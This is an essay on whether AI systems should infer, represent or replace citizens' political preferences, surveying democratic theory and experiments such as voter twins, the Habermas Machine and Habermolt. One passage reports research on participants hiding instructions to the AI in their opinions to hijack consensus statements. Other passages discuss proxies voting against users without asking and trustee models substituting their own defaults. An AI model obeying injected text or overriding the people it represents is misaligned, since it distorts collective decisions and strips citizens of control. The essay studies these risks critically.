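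Suppose Landru's predictions are accurate and nobody has tampered with it. Some citizens want to ban evening work meetings and others want no rule, so one of Landru's first laws allows the meetings on two evenings a week. Whether the citizens have lost anything by getting their law this way depends on what democracy is for.

### Satisfying preferences

One answer is that political power is legitimate when its decisions fairly satisfy the preferences of the people subject to it. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, calls this aggregative democracy. On this view, votes are a poor way to measure preferences because they are infrequent and carry little information. Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" that would supplement or replace votes with data about people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolism. If Landru used such data well, an aggregative democrat would have to consider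 it an improvement on elections.

The data are hard to use well. Maya has accepted evening meetings for years, but she might vote to ban them, because a ban would let her go home without falling behind colleagues who stay. Her behavior without a ban is weak evidence of whether she wants one. Lechterman adds that some preferences are hateful. Even if Landru accurately measured a wish to dominate others, somebody would still have to decide whether it should count.

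Landru also has to combine the preferences it finds. Researchers who want AI to serve everyone's preferences often rely on a theorem by John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and that everyone has the same factual beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility for an outcome must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

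U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the fixed weight the system gives it. If a ban on evening meetings is worth 3 to Maya and −2 to her manager, equal weights give a total of 1 and the ban passes. But utilities have no natural unit, as Villiger noted about parenthood, so the manager's numbers would describe his preferences just as well if they were all doubled. The ban would then be worth −4 to him, the total would be −1, and the ban would fail. Harsanyi defended equal weights by asking what someone would choose if she were equally likely to turn out to be anyone. That argument helps only if everyone's utilities are already on a common scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that choosing the scale needs a moral justification that the theory of utility doesn't supply.

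### One set of rankings, several winners

Landru could avoid comparing how strongly people feel by using only the order in which they rank the options. This creates a different difficulty, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, illustrate with seven voters. Applied to evening meetings, their example looks like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
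|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban | Two evenings a week | No rule |
| 2 | Two evenings a week | No rule | Ban |
| 1 | No rule | Two evenings a week | Ban |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the ban becomes law, because four of the seven voters rank it first. The Borda count instead gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. Two evenings a week then wins with 9 points, against 8 for the ban and 4 for no rule. Both methods are defensible, since a majority prefers the ban and nobody ranks two evenings last. Landru knows all seven rankings perfectly and still can't tell from them which law the voters want as a group.

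Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option Landru enacts, there is another that two thirds of voters prefer.

A request for the "best compromise" is also ambiguous. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of with one that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of. If the parties are the same size, the first has 45% support overall and the second has 32.5%. A system that looks for the highest total will pick the first, while one that looks for some support in both parties will pick the second, which about two thirds of people don't approve of.

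These examples assume that counting people's preferences doesn't change them, but Revel and Pénigaud argue that preferences depend partly on the options people think they have and on how they express them. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answerable to their neighbours. The two can produce different results, and neither result has a better claim to be what the people really want.

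They conclude that no collective will exists independently of the procedures for finding it. Polls and elections can still produce "reasonable representations", which respond to real changes in opinion but are interpretations and may be wrong. A government that forgets this and claims to embody the people's will perfectly can silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. For example, a citizen who protested against Landru's law could be told that Landru had already taken her protest into account.

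A defender of Landru can accept that elections give only one representation of the public among several, and reply that citizens could choose the Borda count by referendum and let a machine apply it. The referendum would answer the objection that the method is arbitrary, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks elections have a purpose besides measuring what people already want.

### Forming a judgement together

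Deliberative democrats think that citizens partly work out what they want by exchanging reasons. Jürgen Habermas, the best known of them, describes politics as having two tracks, in Revel and Pénigaud's account. On the first, people discover problems and form opinions in cafés, unions, newspapers and online, without having to decide anything. On the second, parliaments, courts and agencies make binding decisions and have to justify them to the public. We can presume that those decisions are reasonable, though fallible, as long as the institutions respond to public debate and are accountable to it.

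Landru would use public debate only as data. If Maya's brother argues that evening meetings push parents out of good jobs, Landru can record how strongly he believes it and how many people agree, but it doesn't have to answer him. The two-evening rule may not have a justification that anybody believes. Parliaments also pass odd compromises, but a minister then has to defend them.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that AI models standing in for citizens treat citizens' preferences as fixed at the last survey. More frequent surveys would help, but they wouldn't replace the experience of seeing a question from an opponent's side and changing one's mind because of it, which Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in its own right. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* adds that citizens need some control over how they form their political beliefs, whatever kind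 of democracy they live in. That control would matter even more under Landru, since anyone who could shift people's beliefs without their noticing could change the law.

A more ambitious Landru might simulate the missing debate and enact what citizens would conclude. A human precedent is the deliberative poll, in which James Fishkin brings together a random sample of people, gives them information and time to argue, and polls them before and after to learn what the public would think under better conditions. Revel and Pénigaud note that the result is hypothetical, since most of the public never had the discussion. Landru's simulation would involve no actual discussion among citizens.

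Farrell and Han also think politics shapes preferences, but they put less faith in reasoned discussion. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people mostly form their political views as members of lasting groups, such as churches, unions and parties, and accept defeat because they expect to bargain again and perhaps win. Under Landru, a union could still try to persuade the public, but it couldn't trade its support on one bill for concessions on another.

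Government by inferred preferences would also affect the citizens themselves. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* recalls Alexis de Tocqueville's defence of the American jury in the 1830s. He thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but that serving on one taught people to take responsibility. Landru's citizens would get good laws but no practice in taking responsibility. The essay concedes that modern democracies provide little such practice, so the loss would be smaller than a comparison with ancient Athens suggests.

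Revel and Pénigaud propose two tests for any picture of the public. The *mirror* criterion requires that citizens be able to recognise themselves in it. The *reflective* criterion requires that they have had the chance to consider what they want in light of other people's conflicting values. An ordinary opinion poll can meet the first but not the second, and the same is true of Landru if it works from data without consulting citizens.

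Revel and Pénigaud would prefer a tool they call an AI Reflector. It would ask people open questions, confront them with facts and testimony that challenge their answers, and then summarise where they agree and where they can't. People would be free to reject the summary. Revel and Pénigaud admit that even this tool would not make people into a group, because each person talks to a machine. The members of a citizens' assembly spend weekends together and come to regard its proposals as their joint work.

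### Equal power and freedom from domination

Some theories of democracy focus more on who has power over whom than on how people reach decisions. Lazar and Manuali cite the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that all political power should ultimately answer to a procedure in which every citizen has an equal say. A king violates this by standing above everyone else. Lechterman points out that a machine ruler such as Landru might not, because it wouldn't live among its subjects or enjoy privileges at their expense. People who object to monarchy as a social hierarchy may therefore have no objection to Landru.

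They can still object to the power of the people who design and maintain the software. Somebody chose the Borda count, decided which data to use, and will decide when the software needs an update. Unless citizens share equally in those choices, the engineers rank above them. Giving each citizen's data equal weight in a calculation also isn't the same as giving each citizen an equal vote. Maya can vote against every preference her calendar suggests, but her data counts however Landru interprets it.

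Philip Pettit defends a republican tradition in which people are unfree if they live under a power they can't control, even when it treats them well. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness is up to the master. Pettit therefore requires "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share" (quoted in Revel and Pénigaud).

Landru's laws change with citizens' preferences only while it works as designed, which limits any claim its defenders could make that citizens control it. If it began to drift, citizens would need to be able to notice, overrule it and replace it. If they can do none of these things, their freedom depends on the software continuing to work properly. Citizens who can do all three still govern themselves to a considerable degree, and Landru is then closer to a powerful civil service than to a sovereign.

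### Laws that people can call their own

For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, people are free under laws that express their general will. Revel and Pénigaud explain that he used the term for both the result of a majority vote held under certain conditions and the decision each person would reach after due reflection. Landru separates the two, because it might predict what everyone would decide on reflection without anyone voting. The same ambiguity arose over whether Maya must actually reflect on a purpose for it to be her own.

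More recent philosophers, including Anna Stilz, have connected democracy with people's interest in seeing their institutions as their own. In Lechterman's version of the argument, people ruled by an AI would reasonably feel alienated from the world it made, even if it always served their interests, because the laws would not come from their own agency. Lazar and Manuali cite Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl on the related idea that citizens achieve genuine self-determination when political engagement brings their values closer together. Inferring people's preferences more accurately would not address either concern.

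Lechterman is unsure how much weight alienation should carry, and thinks many people might accept it in return for much less injustice. That seems right, since a minority that loses every election may not see the laws as its own either, and might reasonably prefer a machine that gave it some of what it wanted. Alienation is a real loss, but the argument doesn't show that it outweighs every gain.

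### What citizens can authorise

Slater thinks that a people which hands over all its important decisions is no longer the author of its life, even if it voted to do so, as Landru's citizens did. Slater's example is an office assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she was about to order the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to handle such things, she would have no complaint, but she still wouldn't have made the decision herself. Slater also thinks that a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru might well not be enough for self-government, because by the time of each vote many adults would be living under an arrangement they had never had a chance to reject.

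Authorisation also has to be informed. Slater argues that people can't take responsibility for a law if they know nothing about it or the reasons for it. Citizens therefore can't authorise Landru's choice if it can't explain why it chose two evenings over a ban. If it can explain, they could vote on its proposals, much as Irish voters decided on abortion in a referendum whose question a citizens' assembly had helped to set.

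Slater requires only that some people can follow the explanation and pass it on, so his standard can be met even if hardly anyone understands the laws they live under, as is arguably the case now. Revel and Pénigaud require more, because they think the rules for transferring power must be evident to everyone, and everyone must know that they are. Vote counting is simple enough to follow even for people who can't follow a pension reform.

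This matters most to the losers, because someone who has watched the count has a reason to accept the result even if she hates it. Lazar and Manuali point out that when a language model picks the winner, nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce its reasoning, or rule out that somebody steered it. Landru could instead pick the winner with a published formula, but the ballots going into the formula would still be inferences, and each citizen could check only her own.

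Revel and Pénigaud give two further reasons against making such results binding. The first is that a language model has no principles that people could hold it to, as they could with a judge or a minister. The second is that if people come to believe a system knows better than they do, they will have no basis for challenging it. Making officials answer for everything the system did would reduce the first problem, but the second would get worse as the system improved.

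### Information or procedure

None of this rules out predicting what citizens think. Defenders of prediction in policymaking distinguish between using it to inform a decision and making it part of the decision procedure. A ministry drafting a law on evening meetings could use a model to predict who is likely to object. If the model predicted that night-shift nurses would fear losing their handover meetings, the ministry could talk to them before the bill reached parliament. The ministry could also check whether its beliefs about public opinion were right. People whom voters can remove would still make the decision.

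Cerina and Rouméas (2025), in *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling*, likewise argue that detailed AI predictions of how people will vote may be desirable for electoral democracy. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* recommends giving public preferences an important role in policy where reasonable ethical theories disagree, but only after an attempt to reduce bias and prejudice in those preferences. Where the theories agree, it holds that public preferences shouldn't prevail, however widespread. This protects minorities from a hostile public, but gives considerable power to whoever decides when the theories agree.

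Predictions meant to inform decisions can come to determine them without anyone deciding that they should. Slater's politicians began by taking Landru's advice and ended by copying it. A minister who had to justify departing from a forecast, but not following it, would soon stop departing from it. Defenders also suggest that policymakers could use predictions to justify their proposals, which seems the riskiest use. A minister who says that a model expects 70% of people to accept a law gives them some evidence about one another but no reason for the law, and she may use the prediction as an excuse not to ask them.

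### A proxy for every citizen

Personal agents might avoid some of the objections to Landru. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a bot that would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. Each citizen would provide the data and survey answers used to train their bot. The bots could reduce the role of politicians or replace them. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% among Chinese respondents and 31% among British ones.

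Lechterman doubts that politicians exist only because citizens can't all meet in one place. Politicians also find experts, assess problems nobody has surveyed, and negotiate deals. Voters can hold them to account, and everyone else is free to do other work. He thinks negotiating bots might represent preferences in more detail and still produce worse laws. He is equally sceptical of running a chatbot for office, as people tried in Russia and New Zealand, because answering voters' questions is a small part of the job. Some newer projects are more modest. *Synthetic political actors* describes how Takahiro Anno's campaign in Japan used AI to collect voters' concerns on a large scale, without suggesting that it should replace human judgement.

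Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more hopeful in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). They imagine voters authorising a proxy that uses their views to vote for them on hundreds of questions, and consults them when it is unclear how they would vote or when an issue matters a lot to them. Ballots could offer more than yes or no, and one badly worded clause wouldn't hold up a popular idea for years. If everyone had equal access, people too busy to follow politics would count for as much as those with more time. The two writers would even consider proxies for children and future generations, whom nobody can consult now.

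Authorised proxies have an important advantage over Landru, because Maya can instruct, overrule or dismiss hers. But a confident proxy may still not ask her when it should. For example, it could infer from her calendar, with near certainty, that she opposes a ban on evening meetings, and vote against the ban even though she wants it. It would do better to ask her whenever a question is new or her reasons matter, however confident it is.

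Voting also differs from choosing dinners or planning journeys, which Maya might hand over to an assistant, because her vote helps make laws for everyone else. Other citizens have an interest in whether she has thought about them before she votes. John Stuart Mill, whom the Cosmos Institute quotes, valued public duties partly because they call on a person "to weigh interests not his own". A proxy could include Maya's concern for others in its model of her, but she would no longer have to think about them.

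Proxies might also make groups less wise. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all their proxies ran on one model and made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Lazar and Manuali ask whether proxies would think as diversely as the people they represent. They accept that the experiment is worth running, since politicians often represent people badly, but they would keep language models well away from formal decisions.

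Schneier and Sanders share part of this worry. They write in AI Frontiers that people form their political preferences through education and debate, and that citizens who let proxies debate for them could lose the ability to do it themselves. They also point out that people already leave most decisions to institutions they barely understand. Using a proxy for a vote on drainage rates would change little, but if citizens used proxies for everything, nobody would be left to notice when the proxies went wrong.

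### Agreeing on rules

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the aim of maximising humanity's combined preferences with rules that people negotiate for each kind of AI system. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, adding up their preferences favours allowing it. But a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto, even though they are far fewer, because mutual respect requires taking their claim seriously.

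This kind of agreement doesn't require measuring everyone's gains and losses on a single scale. People can accept the same rule for different reasons, and they can agree on what a system must not do without agreeing on what would be best. Gabriel (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than to identify the true ones. He and Geoff Keeling later described alignment as the fair treatment of claims. On a view like this, a nurse who would lose her job because of a new rule has a claim that small benefits to thousands of office workers can't simply outweigh.

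Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to agree, but children and people in poor countries may have nobody to negotiate for them, while AI companies can send lawyers. A bargain can also benefit everyone and still be unfair, since people with nothing to fall back on will accept very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this and suggest starting from a fair bargaining position, or requiring that nobody could reasonably reject the result, but somebody would still have to judge which positions are fair and which objections are reasonable.

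If the parties can't agree, each can sometimes run their own system, as long as it does little harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that AI could follow rules people would hypothetically agree to. This is sensible for filling gaps in a real agreement, such as how a self-driving car should treat a road sign its designers never considered. But using it to replace the agreement would recreate Landru, with the AI predicting people's consent instead of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if we want AI to follow standards we would collectively endorse, we need to make sure there is a "we" to endorse them.

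A public will can take a long time to build. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Han describe David Robinson's study of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients and donors' families, who understood fairness differently. It took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. Robinson found that the debate had shaped people's beliefs about which formula would be acceptable. A good predictor might have proposed a formula within a week, but at the start there may have been no agreed answer to predict.

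## Experiments with AI systems that represent citizens

Researchers have started testing whether AI could shorten debates like the one over kidneys, or stand in for citizens who don't take part. Some systems predict how a person would vote. Others collect people's opinions and draft a text that the group might accept. Most of the studies are small, and none of the systems has made a decision that binds the public.

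### Voter twins in Brazil

César Hidalgo, who proposed giving every citizen a bot, tested part of the idea in 2024 with Umberto Grandi and Jairo Gudiño-Rosero. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), reprints the study and builds on it. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had used a website that showed them pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies and gave details such as their age, education and political leaning. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

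The researchers called these models digital twins, but in this test the models used only demographic facts about the people whose choices they predicted. That made them more like the population-based predictor in medicine than a twin of a particular person. They were still more accurate than the assumption that people always pick their own side's policies. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for that assumption. The models also predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate with 65% to 77% accuracy, although party loyalty gives no basis for predicting those choices.

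The predictions helped estimate the group's opinion from very few people. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding predictions for about a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. The gain was much smaller when the researchers started with the choices of a quarter of the volunteers.

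The volunteers never saw the predictions, so they couldn't correct them. Some predictions also changed when the same two policies appeared in the opposite order. All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than non-graduates', even after the researchers balanced the training data.

### How accurate twins can elect the wrong candidate

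Differences in accuracy between groups can matter more than overall accuracy. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 voters favour candidate A and 480 favour B. Their twins vote for them, and correctly represent 90% of A's supporters and 98% of B's:

| Voters | Twins voting for A | Twins voting for B |
|---|---|---|
| 520 who favour A | 468 | 52 |
| 480 who favour B | about 10 | about 470 |
| Total | about 478 | about 522 |

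The twins are right about 94% of the voters but still elect B. If they had been 94% accurate for each candidate's supporters, A would have won by about 518 to 482. In an election this close, A loses if the twins misread over 20 more of A's supporters than of B's. A developer who reported only the 94% figure would not warn voters that uneven errors could change the result.

### Voting for people who stay away

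Twins can also do the opposite, predicting most individuals' choices wrongly but getting much of the overall result right. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, gave language models the survey answers of real voters and compared the models' ballots with the voters' own. In American presidential elections, the ballots matched 84.5% of the time. The models did far worse in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents had voted on which local projects to fund. On a measure that compares projects two at a time, the match with individual ballots was 28% in a trial survey and under 6% in the actual vote.

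The lists of winning projects matched much better, at about 70% on average, when the researchers counted the ballots with proportional rules. Aarau actually used one of these rules, the *method of equal shares*. It divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if the people who voted for it can cover its cost from their shares. The more common method, which funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out, produced a considerably worse match.

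Majumdar and colleagues tested whether AI could represent people who would otherwise not vote. Non-voters leave no ballots to check predictions against, so the researchers removed the ballots of real voters whose survey answers suggested low political engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions. They then replaced some of the missing ballots with the models' predictions. In one test with 252 voters, predictions replaced the ballots of 94 of the 126 less engaged voters. Under equal shares, this restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the result from all the real ballots than replacing randomly chosen voters did.

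However, the advantage of AI over random replacement averaged less than one extra project. The equal shares counting rule also keeps results stable without AI. With 80% of Aarau's voters missing, 84% of the original winning projects still won. A city worried about low turnout could adopt this rule first and see how much of the problem remains.

The people in the test had also voted and filled in surveys, despite their low engagement or trust. People who never vote may want quite different things. Majumdar and colleagues say that AI shouldn't represent people who abstain deliberately, but a missing vote doesn't show whether a resident is protesting or can't work the website. The city could get permission by asking people to sign up for an AI representative, though those who distrust institutions might be the least likely to sign up.

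### Delegates and trustees

A representative can vote as her constituents would or use her own judgement about what is good for them. Political theorists call the first a *delegate* and the second a *trustee*. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) compares AI versions of the two.

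As a delegate, a language model predicted how a person with a given biography would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes or a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores using a standard formula from economics:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + …

u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ is the score for the next five, and α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a model scores a ban on evening meetings at 40 for Maya in the first period and 70 in the second, and scores having no ban at 60 and 40. Using only these two periods, an α of 0.5 gives the ban 75 points and no ban 80, so the trustee votes against the ban. An α of 1 gives the ban 110 and no ban 100, so the trustee votes for it, which means that whoever sets α can change Maya's vote without learning anything new about her.

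The researchers also recorded each model's default, the answer it gave when they described no voter. On policies that divide experts, the defaults leaned liberal. The table, based on *From Delegates to Trustees*, shows how often the votes on those policies matched the default.

| Simulated voters | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
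| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

When the models chose votes based on Republicans' long-term interests, they mostly chose the votes they would cast themselves. Support for more immigration was 59% under the delegates and 92% under the trustees.

Trustees also voted more often with experts on subjects where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, which is the main argument for using trustees. But the models' defaults matched the experts' view on all of these policies, so the trustees may have moved towards the experts either by weighing voters' interests or by returning to their defaults. To tell which, researchers would need to test policies on which a model's default differs from the experts' view.

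No citizens took part in the experiment. A language model wrote all 100 biographies, including the political views in them, so the results show how models behave when asked to act as trustees, but not whether real voters would accept their decisions. A real Republican might reject the trustee's vote immediately, or might change her mind after hearing its reasons. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker want future studies to ask people, and say that any system acting as a trustee should tell its users so.

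### A proposal for shareholders

Shareholder votes might be a safer place to try AI representatives. Many small investors own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf knowing little about what they want. When the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did so. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each investor a model that learns her views from questions and interviews. The model would predict her vote on each proposal, tell her how it had voted and why, and let her correct it. A correction made after a vote would affect only later votes.

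They haven't tested the system, and the result of a vote could depend on whether a fund rounds each prediction to a yes or a no or keeps it as a probability. Suppose three investors own 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and their predicted chances of supporting a proposal are 55%, 10% and 60%. With rounding, the first and third investors count as supporters, and the proposal passes with 65%. If the fund instead multiplies each investor's share by their chance of support and adds the results, the proposal gets 40.5% and fails. Better predictions would make the two methods agree more often, but until then someone has to choose between them.

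Fulay, Demir and colleagues also propose that, as models improve, they go beyond acting as delegates and predict how an investor would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. This brings back the difficulties with trustees. They suggest showing investors these predictions for approval, so that investors could at least refuse them.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps people write a shared statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, first published in 2024, in which British participants used it. Up to five people each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted many group statements. A reward model predicted from each person's paragraph how they would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings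 to pick the most promising ones.

After this simulated election, the participants themselves ranked the surviving drafts, criticised the winner in writing, ranked a set of revised drafts, and chose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question. Although the machine inferred people's rankings, they could check the results and reject them. But they couldn't see the drafts that the simulated election had eliminated, one of which might have suited them better. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes.

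Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people acting as mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%. The machine took seconds to write its statements, while the human mediators took minutes. Groups ended up less divided than they had started. To check whether polished statements had nudged people, the researchers looked for a link between bias in the statements and changes in people's views, and found none.

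The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the criticisms gave minorities more than proportional weight. A group looking for wording that everyone can accept has good reason to pay extra attention to those who object, but a government that read the revised statement as a measure of public opinion would overestimate how many people hold minority views.

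Because the participants never spoke to one another, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the process as a very controlled form of deliberation. Privacy may have helped people to be frank, since nobody would judge them for their views, but it also meant that nobody had to answer an opponent directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's further objection that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus.

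Tessler and colleagues hope to involve far more people, perhaps 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and then for all 1,000 residents, who could inspect the statements at every stage. But a view held by one resident in ten would have little support at most tables, and might disappear from the statements before anyone noticed how common it was. Simply asking the machine for a text that 1,000 people will endorse could also produce something too bland to use.

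A participant might also try to cheat by hiding instructions to the AI in her written opinion. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British deliberation experiment to simulate such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, and found that the attacks' success depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetoric used. The thesis also tests ways to detect attacks and train models to resist them.

### Several statements instead of one

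People who disagree about abortion may have no common position worth writing down. *Generative social choice* therefore describes a way to find a short list of statements that represents the different views in proportion to their support. With five statements, a view held by a fifth of the population should get about one of them.

People answer survey questions about their opinions, and a language model infers how well any statement, including one nobody has seen yet, would represent each person. One of the instructions in *Generative Social Choice* (2025) has the model rate, from 1 to 6, how many of the specific details in a person's opinion a statement contains. This guards against vague, inoffensive statements. The system also groups people with similar opinions and drafts a statement for each group.

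The original study, *Generative Social Choice* (2023), produced five statements on abortion, of which three were clearly pro-choice and one clearly pro-life. In a separate survey, most people thought the statement assigned to them represented their opinion well. Ratings from real people are a better check than another prediction would be, but participants couldn't rewrite the statements, and a list of five positions doesn't settle what the law should be.

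### Deliberating without the user

The Habermas Machine still requires people to turn up and write, but Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents do this for them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *HABERMOLT* that an agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for her, propose shared statements and rank everyone's proposals. A voting rule picks the winning statement. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

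The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. On a similarity scale where 1 means practically the same, opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, although almost all the agents had a substantial record of their users' views. Longer records didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions were based on fresh interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual, but the pattern suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected the language model instead of their users.

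Users could edit everything, including their agent's memory, opinions and rankings, and a weekly email pointed them to the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or may not have checked them. The second explanation is at least as likely, given that people in the YouTube experiment by Barua and colleagues rarely adjusted their feeds until something prompted them.

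Habermolt can also change a result while everyone is away. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents rank it. Until then, part of the result depends on an assumption that neither the users nor their agents made. When a user corrects her agent's memory, the correction affects what the agent does next but not the opinions it has already submitted, so the more opinions it has submitted, the more she has to find and fix herself.

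Low and colleagues found that the site's method produced statements that suited the agents better than those from nine alternatives, though the statements contained little practical detail. AI judges assessed this by comparing the statements with the agents' opinions and records. If an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement could score well by repeating the misunderstanding.

### Endorsing a written value

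The moral graph relies on interviews about what people attend to in a difficult case, and it lets them see more of what the AI infers about them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested it with 500 Americans. A chatbot turned each interview into a short "values card", which the participant could edit until she was satisfied. This is closer to endorsement than anything a voter twin requires, because she sees the system's description of her before it is used.

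The next step gave the AI more influence. Participants read stories by GPT-4 about someone who moves from one value to another, then judged which value was wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues had designed the stories to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could find out by giving another group equally convincing stories in which the person moves the other way.

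The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C also gets credit for the support that B received. This helped "informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion. It rose towards the top as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a way for experience to gain influence without anyone appointing experts. However, the counting method also helped decide which value won, and the participants didn't choose it.

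The 89% who called the result fair were judging only whether their own value was in a fair position, after seeing it beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Three quarters also said they had gained respect for other participants. These answers are encouraging, coming from people who disagreed about abortion, but the participants had spent about 15 minutes on the task, and no chatbot had yet been trained on the result.

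### Living with the result

The voter-twin studies measure how well predictions match people's choices, while the drafting studies mostly measure agreement or satisfaction. No participant in either kind of study had to live with a decision she had opposed. A woman who thinks her value is placed fairly on a chart may still think a law that closes her local clinic is unfair.

Surveys about AI in politics don't fill this gap. Gudiño-Rosero cites one in which over 60% of people would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was helping to run it. Those respondents hadn't seen what such a system produces. In the Japanese city of Tama, a candidate offering an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018, and another attempt in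 2022 won 516. Voters may have tired of the idea or had better candidates to choose from.

A city that already lets residents vote on its budget could run a more informative trial. In some districts, chosen at random, only residents' own ballots would count. In the others, residents who expected to miss the vote could authorise an AI representative to vote for them. Researchers could then ask supporters of losing projects whether they accepted the result, and check whether they voted again the following year.

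Such a trial would still provide little evidence about whether people keep the ability to judge public questions for themselves. To test this, researchers could compare people who had argued face to face, people who had used something like the Habermas Machine, and people whose agents had done all the arguing. A year later, they could ask each person to explain, without help, the best case for the other side of a new question. Low and colleagues think some of Habermolt's users may change their minds after reading what their agents agreed to, but say the site provides no way to determine whether the discussion caused the change. Tessler and colleagues also consider it an open question whether people need to build trust in one another before they will accept an agreement for long.
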